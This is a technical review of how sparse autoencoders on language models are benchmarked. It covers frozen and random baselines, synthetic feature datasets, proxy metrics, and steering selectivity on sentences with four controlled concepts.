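The baselines are only partly random. A Frozen Decoder still has a fully trained encoder, which alone determines when each latent activates. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents activate. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a trained Gemma autoencoder. Interpretability stayed at 0.790, and the score for probing with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857. These two scores therefore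 can't show that a latent's direction is right. However, a Frozen Decoder's good scores don't show that its latents are meaningless, because they may activate for real concepts even though their directions are arbitrary.

The Frozen Encoder is the better control for interpretability, and it did much worse than the trained autoencoder. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

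The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn more than one might think. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that this version can't learn meaningful directions. That is right for an exact match. But let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, as almost any feature would be in 2,304 dimensions. The latent can move to

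0.8r + 0.6f,

which has a similarity of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong partial match. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the match at about 0.31. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial matches of 0.6 are not the whole reason for the good scores.

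In the causal editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the target fact and about 1 for the others, which averages 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. This means that none of them could edit the facts there, so their similar scores are not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

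Frozen TopK autoencoders also scored close to trained ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success with known directions was an artefact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow, because they had just argued that these metrics can't confirm that an autoencoder has recovered the true features. TopK might recover many more of Gemma's features than the other designs without any of the four scores showing it.

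Another way to build a baseline is to randomise the language model and train the autoencoder normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that latents from random and trained transformers were similarly interpretable. Another version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". Latents from a random transformer can't describe anything the network learned, but they may still describe something real, since information about the words survives random layers, as it did for the sentiment probes on BERT.

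### A larger test with related features

Real features depend on each other, unlike those in the 100-dimensional test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are active at a time. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees of parents and children. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at once. The dataset also has random correlations between features, and some features are much more frequent than others.

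This test is easier by the compressed sensing measure, which requires about 34 × ln(16384/34) ≈ 210 dimensions, while the activations have 768. The directions are also less crowded, as a feature's similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.36 for random directions in the earlier test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model of Gemma-2-2B's size would have a similar level of crowding if it stored a billion features.

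They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They scored the directions by matched cosine similarity, which pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the average similarity. They also used F1 scores, as in the Othello experiments, to measure how well each latent's activity predicts its closest feature.

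Several findings from language models reappeared:

- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents by both measures, despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction and poor latents.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.
- When more latents could be active, they missed fewer occurrences of their features, but more of their activations were false alarms.
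- Supervised probes beat the latents. The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, and linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974.

The last result shows that a linear method could read the information from the activations, so missing information doesn't explain the autoencoders' shortfall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are linear directions. This must be correct for their own data, because they built the features as linear directions. For language models, it shows only that the familiar failures can occur when the assumption holds. The assumption might also be wrong, and they acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. Part of the shortfall also comes from the test's design, because giving the autoencoders a quarter as many latents as features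 encourages mixtures like the one along (0.6, 0.8).

The ranking of designs is not settled. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and measured the average similarity between true and learned features. With 20 active latents, TopK scored highest, at 0.64, and Matryoshka lowest, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first but did not test TopK, and the two teams used different recovery scores and training settings. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery. Whether better reconstruction goes with better recovery therefore seems to depend on which designs one compares.

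### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It starts with the remainder r₀ = x and repeats two steps k times:

1. Find the latent whose direction w has the largest dot product with the remainder.
2. Subtract the part of the remainder along that direction: r_{t+1} = r_t − (w · r_t) w.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this reduced the explained variance for every design except Matching Pursuit. For Matching Pursuit, explained variance rose while matched cosine similarity and F1 fell. They conclude that the method exploits accidental overlaps between directions instead of learning the features.

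The calculation with random directions could explain this result, because Matching Pursuit chooses its latents one at a time, as that calculation assumed. With 4,096 random directions and 25 choices, the same estimate gives about 70 percent of the squared length explained in 256 dimensions, but about 20 percent in 1,536. With more directions relative to the number of dimensions, the method can reconstruct activations better without using the true features. Trained directions are not random, so these figures illustrate the trend and don't predict the measured scores. They show why a more powerful way of choosing latents can make good reconstruction a less reliable sign that the true features have been recovered.

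### Which proxy metrics track recovery

Chanin used the same artificial data to test the proxy metrics themselves. He trained 35 autoencoders, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and asked whether those with better scores also had higher matched cosine similarity. The metrics came from SAEBench, a widely used collection, and he adapted them to the artificial features. Besides sparse probing, he tested two that involve deleting latents:

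- Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe, for example one for "doctor" trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when one deletes the N latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the N latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

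The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and matched cosine similarity, where 1 means that both put the autoencoders in the same order:

| Metric | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

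Sparse probing did best. As a check, Chanin also probed for rare features that the autoencoders had no room to represent. The correlation with recovery should be low for these features, and it was between 0.01 and 0.23. Targeted probe perturbation failed this check because its correlations were higher for the rare features than for the features it should have measured.

Spurious correlation removal has a reasonable correlation at its usual setting of 10 latents, but it scored a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This makes it a poor metric to optimize. On Gemma, scores on this metric and on targeted probe perturbation could also fall as training progressed. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

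The success of sparse probing is compatible with the frozen baselines scoring almost as well as trained autoencoders. When an autoencoder trains normally, its encoder and directions tend to improve together, so a test of the encoder can rank autoencoders by the quality of their directions. Freezing or shuffling the directions breaks this link. Probing can therefore help to choose between autoencoder designs that are trained normally, but a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder found the right directions.

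It also barely distinguishes between good autoencoders. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly all 35 of them, although their matched cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. To test whether the metrics can detect smaller differences between autoencoders on a language model, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs on Gemma, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores differed between designs by clearly more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the others, the best design changed with the random start. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for a set of very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the similar ones, so the metrics agreed less when comparing similar autoencoders, which is what researchers usually need them for.

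A completely random autoencoder scored lower than the trained one on Gemma, even with the same number of active latents. Its interpretability was 0.69 against 0.79, its probing accuracy with five latents was 0.74 against 0.86, and its causal editing score was 0.29 against 0.70. A completely random autoencoder is therefore easier to detect than a partly random one, but its probing accuracy of 0.74 still looks respectable compared with the 0.50 expected from guessing.

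It is still unknown whether interpretability and causal editing scores track how well an autoencoder recovers the true features. Both metrics need text, and the artificial activations don't come from text, so Chanin could test these metrics only on language models, whose true features are unknown.

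## Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering on sentences with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used real language models instead of artificial activations. They applied probes, sparse autoencoders and steering to one controlled set of generated sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (the subject matter). The ground truth covers only the sentences, because nobody knows how the two models, Gemma-2-2B and the very small Pythia-70M, store these concepts.

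### The grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar is a list of rules for building sentences, each with a probability. One rule might expand a sentence into a subject, a verb and an object, and another might replace the subject with "the scientist" or "the dragon". Here the choice of words also depends on four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These have 11 values in total and 48 possible combinations. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

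Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They made two values correlate, such as "science" and "positive", by training the probes and autoencoders on data with extra sentences that have both. The concepts stay independent in the test sentences, so a method that has merged the two values will do worse on them.

Their strongest setting is a correlation of 1.0, but the procedure in their appendix can't literally reach it, because sentiment stays evenly distributed outside science. Even if every science sentence is positive, so are a third of the others. If the four domains are equally common, half of all sentences are positive, and the correlation between "science" and "positive" is

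(1/4 − 1/4 × 1/2) / √(3/16 × 1/4) = 0.58.

The reported correlations are therefore probably nominal. If so, 1.0 means that every science sentence is positive, but not every positive sentence is about science, as in the one-way set of shapes, where only triangles could be red.

### Five scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single latents track single concepts. For each value of a concept, Mueller and colleagues find the latent whose activity correlates most strongly with that value on the training sentences, then compute its correlation on the test sentences. They average these correlations within each concept and then across the four concepts. For a probe, they use its raw output in place of a latent's activity.

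Their design avoids two known problems with MCC by selecting latents on a large training set and testing them on independent concepts. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found that MCC could reach 0.83 for pure noise when there were only two examples per latent. They also found that it approached 1 for thoroughly mixed latents when the concepts were highly correlated in the evaluation data.

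The MCC can be low even when no information is missing. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and ten latents each respond to a different tenth of those past-tense sentences and to nothing else. Together the latents identify the tense perfectly, but each has a correlation of only 0.23 with "past".

To tell such cases apart, Mueller and colleagues used four more scores, from Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*. One trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the latents and records how much each latent contributes. In this invented table, each concept's column adds up to 1:

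| Latent | Past tense | Positive | Share of all importance | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |

Disentanglement is high if each latent matters for only one concept. One divides each row by its sum to get shares p, and with K concepts the latent's score is

1 + Σ p log_K p.

Latent A has shares of 1 and 0 and scores 1, while latent C has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0. Weighting each latent by its share of all importance gives 0.75 overall. Without the division that produces the shares, latent A would score only 0.5, even though it is relevant only to tense.

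Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent. It uses the same formula on the columns, with a base-L logarithm for L latents. Past tense scores 0.25 and positive 0.59, for an average of 0.42.

Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the latents. Explicitness measures how simple that classifier can be, based on a plot of error against capacity for a range of classifiers. The explicitness score is 1 if the simplest classifier does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from chance level to zero as capacity increases.

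### Concepts spread over about ten latents

Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9 between concepts, where their performance fell sharply. Their scores were steady up to about 0.5, as were those of SpADE, an autoencoder that activates latents according to their distance from the input. Among the unsupervised methods, TopK and an autoencoder trained on differences between sentences did best. Mueller and colleagues found much the same pattern when they correlated past tense with passive voice.

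All the autoencoder designs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use at most k latents, to measure how many a concept needs. For most designs, the MCC levelled off at about ten latents, close to that of a probe on all the activations. For ReLU autoencoders, it was still rising between 10 and 50. Single latents therefore do worse than probes largely because each concept is spread over several latents. Similarly, single latents in Othello-GPT seemed to respond to a disc only in certain configurations.

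The number ten may be partly due to the grammar. Most of its word lists have more than ten entries, and separate latents for "brilliant" and "remarkable" would each track only part of "positive". The test sentences come from the same grammar, so a probe could also learn the word list rather than the concept, just as a classifier could detect loops by recognising the digit. Testing on words that never appeared in training would show whether either method tracks anything more general than the listed words.

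High disentanglement is also weaker evidence when there are many latents per concept. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues built latents that deliberately mixed the concepts, and disentanglement still rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents per concept grew from 1.5 to 10. The autoencoders here have thousands of latents for four concepts, so one would need to compare their scores with a random autoencoder's.

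### Training on differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the difference-trained design. The autoencoder's input is the activations for one sentence minus those for another. Whatever the two sentences share cancels out, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the remaining difference with as few latents as possible. Two random sentences from the uncorrelated grammar differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average.

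Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the latents match the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. The assumptions include that activations are a linear function of the concepts and that, for any two concepts, some pairs of sentences change one and not the other. The proof allows the concepts to be correlated. In their test with two correlated concepts, the MCC was 0.90 for their method, 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for the best ordinary autoencoder. Each pair in that test changed only one concept, which suits their method.

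Mueller and colleagues report that the MCC of difference-trained autoencoders stayed steady up to a correlation of 1.0, as the theory predicts. They also say that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. These statements can both be true if some positive sentences are not about science. Some pairs of sentences can then differ only in domain, such as a positive science sentence and a positive fantasy sentence, and others only in sentiment, such as a positive and a neutral fantasy sentence. If all positive sentences were about science and all science sentences were positive, there would be no such pairs and the proof would not apply.

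Even with these pairs, the theorem doesn't guarantee the result, because it also assumes that concepts vary continuously, while "science" and "positive" are either present or absent. The MCC can also hide a problem because it is an average. If the correlations for these two values both fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the MCC would fall by only about 0.04.

Another weakness of the comparison between designs is that Mueller and colleagues trained the difference-based autoencoders on the final layer and the others on a middle layer. They say that the other designs tended to do worse on the final layer in pilot experiments, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference-based autoencoders' advantage.

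### Steering one concept and measuring the others

If latents are specific to one concept, steering one should leave the other concepts alone. Mueller and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Select the latent whose activity correlates most strongly with a value such as "science".
2. Set its activity to five times its maximum on the training data and decode the result. Add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that the only change is a push along the latent's direction.
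3. Run the rest of the model and apply a probe for each concept to the final layer. Record the change in the log-odds of every value.

They computed two ratios from the sizes of these changes, leaving out other values of the same concept:

selectivity = latent's effect on its own value / sum of its effects on values of other concepts

independence = own latent's effect on a value / sum of the effects of other concepts' latents on it.

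Neither ratio has a maximum. A science latent that shifted each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment a tenth as much as science would have a selectivity of 1.43. If it shifted them all as much as science, its selectivity would be 0.14. The average scores were:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
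|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Difference-trained | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Difference-trained | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Steering raised the intended value, but it typically changed the other values more in total. With a selectivity of 0.3, a science latent would shift the seven other values, on average, almost half as much as it shifts science. The ratios somewhat overstate the side effects because a shift in tense counts twice, once for past and once for present. Some latents did much better than average, with a selectivity of up to 1.29 and an independence of up to 1.67.

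A stronger correlation in the training data made no consistent difference. Six of the twelve averages rose and six fell. The MCC of the difference-trained autoencoders had been steady, but they were less selective than TopK in all four comparisons.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the side effects don't come from latents interfering with each other.

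### How a specific latent can shift several concepts

Steering pushes the activations along a latent's decoder direction. Chanin's shuffling test showed that this direction can be wrong even if scores based on the latent's activity are good.

Suppose a layer represents science by adding a vector a and positive sentiment by adding a vector b, and that every science sentence in the training data is positive. An autoencoder could then learn these two latents:

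| Latent | Active for | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | science sentences | a + b |
| Second | positive sentences outside science | b |

Together they reconstruct every training sentence perfectly. A positive science sentence needs one active latent instead of two, so the penalty on active latents again favours the mixture. The mixture also needs fewer active latents for differences between random pairs of these sentences, with an average of 0.75 compared with 0.875 for separate latents.

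The first latent responds only to science, so it correlates perfectly with science, even on test sentences where sentiment is independent of science. But steering it also makes a sentence more positive. Steering both latents adds a + 2b, exactly the sum of their separate effects, so they don't interact.

Two latents can have additive effects even when they act on the same part of the activation space. Both latents in the example push along b, and their effects still add up. Additive effects therefore don't establish Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that most pairs of latents act on separate parts of the space. Additivity is also unsurprising when the outcome is a linear probe's output. A transformer's residual stream carries a push forward to the final layer, where the probe sums all the contributions. The difference-trained autoencoders act on the final layer, so if the probe reads those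 same activations, its raw outputs must be additive.

The example can't explain all the results, because the side effects were about as large when the training correlation was only 0.1. When a concept is spread over ten latents, each latent may also represent other properties shared by the sentences that activate it. A latent that responds mainly to "damaged" would track past tense, but its direction would probably also represent negative sentiment. The models may also associate the concepts with each other. Passive voice is common in scientific writing, so a model trained on ordinary text may treat it as a sign of science, even though the two are independent in the grammar. That association could cause side effects even if the latent had no fault.

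### Strength, choice of latent and outcome measure

Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only at five times the maximum, which is far outside the normal range of activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, argues that testing one strength is not enough to judge the trade-off between the intended effect, the side effects and general damage to the model. But selectivity is a ratio, so weaker steering would improve it only if the side effects shrank proportionally more than the intended effect.

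The same steering strength can also affect one latent's concept much more than another's. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that latents with many similar directions nearby tend to need less steering for the same effect. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength for each latent until every latent had the same effect on its own concept.

The choice of latent also matters, because the latent that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that a latent's influence on the output predicts its usefulness for steering much better than the inputs that activate it do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), latents selected by an estimated coefficient had steering effects opposite in sign to that coefficient in 21 to 50 percent of cases,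 depending on the setting.

Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their test with the latents that had the largest gradient attribution, which is a latent's activity multiplied by the gradient of the probe's output. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower, so selecting latents for detection is unlikely to be the main cause of the side effects. However, choosing latents by attribution selects for large effects without penalising side effects.

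They still steered only one latent at a time. If one latent shifts tense by 3 and sentiment by 2, and another shifts them by 3 and −2, steering both changes tense by 6 and leaves sentiment alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly suggests including the related latents into which a concept has split. Steering several latents together could help a good deal, because *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that the effects of a single latent usually span several directions. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more latents than there were varying concepts, its MCC fell substantially but steering became more accurate, which is another reason not to rely on scores for single latents.

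The outcome measure is the least certain part of the test. On ordinary sentences, the final-layer probes were accurate for their own concepts and at chance for the others, but nobody had tested them on activations this far from normal. A change in log-odds also may not change the text the model writes. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steering at a strength of one maximum activation changed the most likely first word or word fragment of the model's answer only 2 to 22 percent of the time.

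Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of generated text. When they steered Gemma towards science after "Once upon a time", it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. They observed that autoencoders trained with a correlation of 1.0 tended to change several concepts in the text at once. Labelling a large sample of steered text for all four concepts would test this properly.

Steering with a supervised direction would help find the source of the side effects, but the published steering scores cover only autoencoders. One could steer along the average difference in activations between past-tense and present-tense sentences, with the other concepts balanced. If this also shifted sentiment, the cause would probably be the model, the steering strength or the probes. If it shifted only tense, the cause would be the autoencoder latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports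 that such difference vectors scored 0.239 on a steering benchmark, compared with 0.165 for latents and 0.543 for a trained method. The benchmark did not explicitly test for effects on other concepts.
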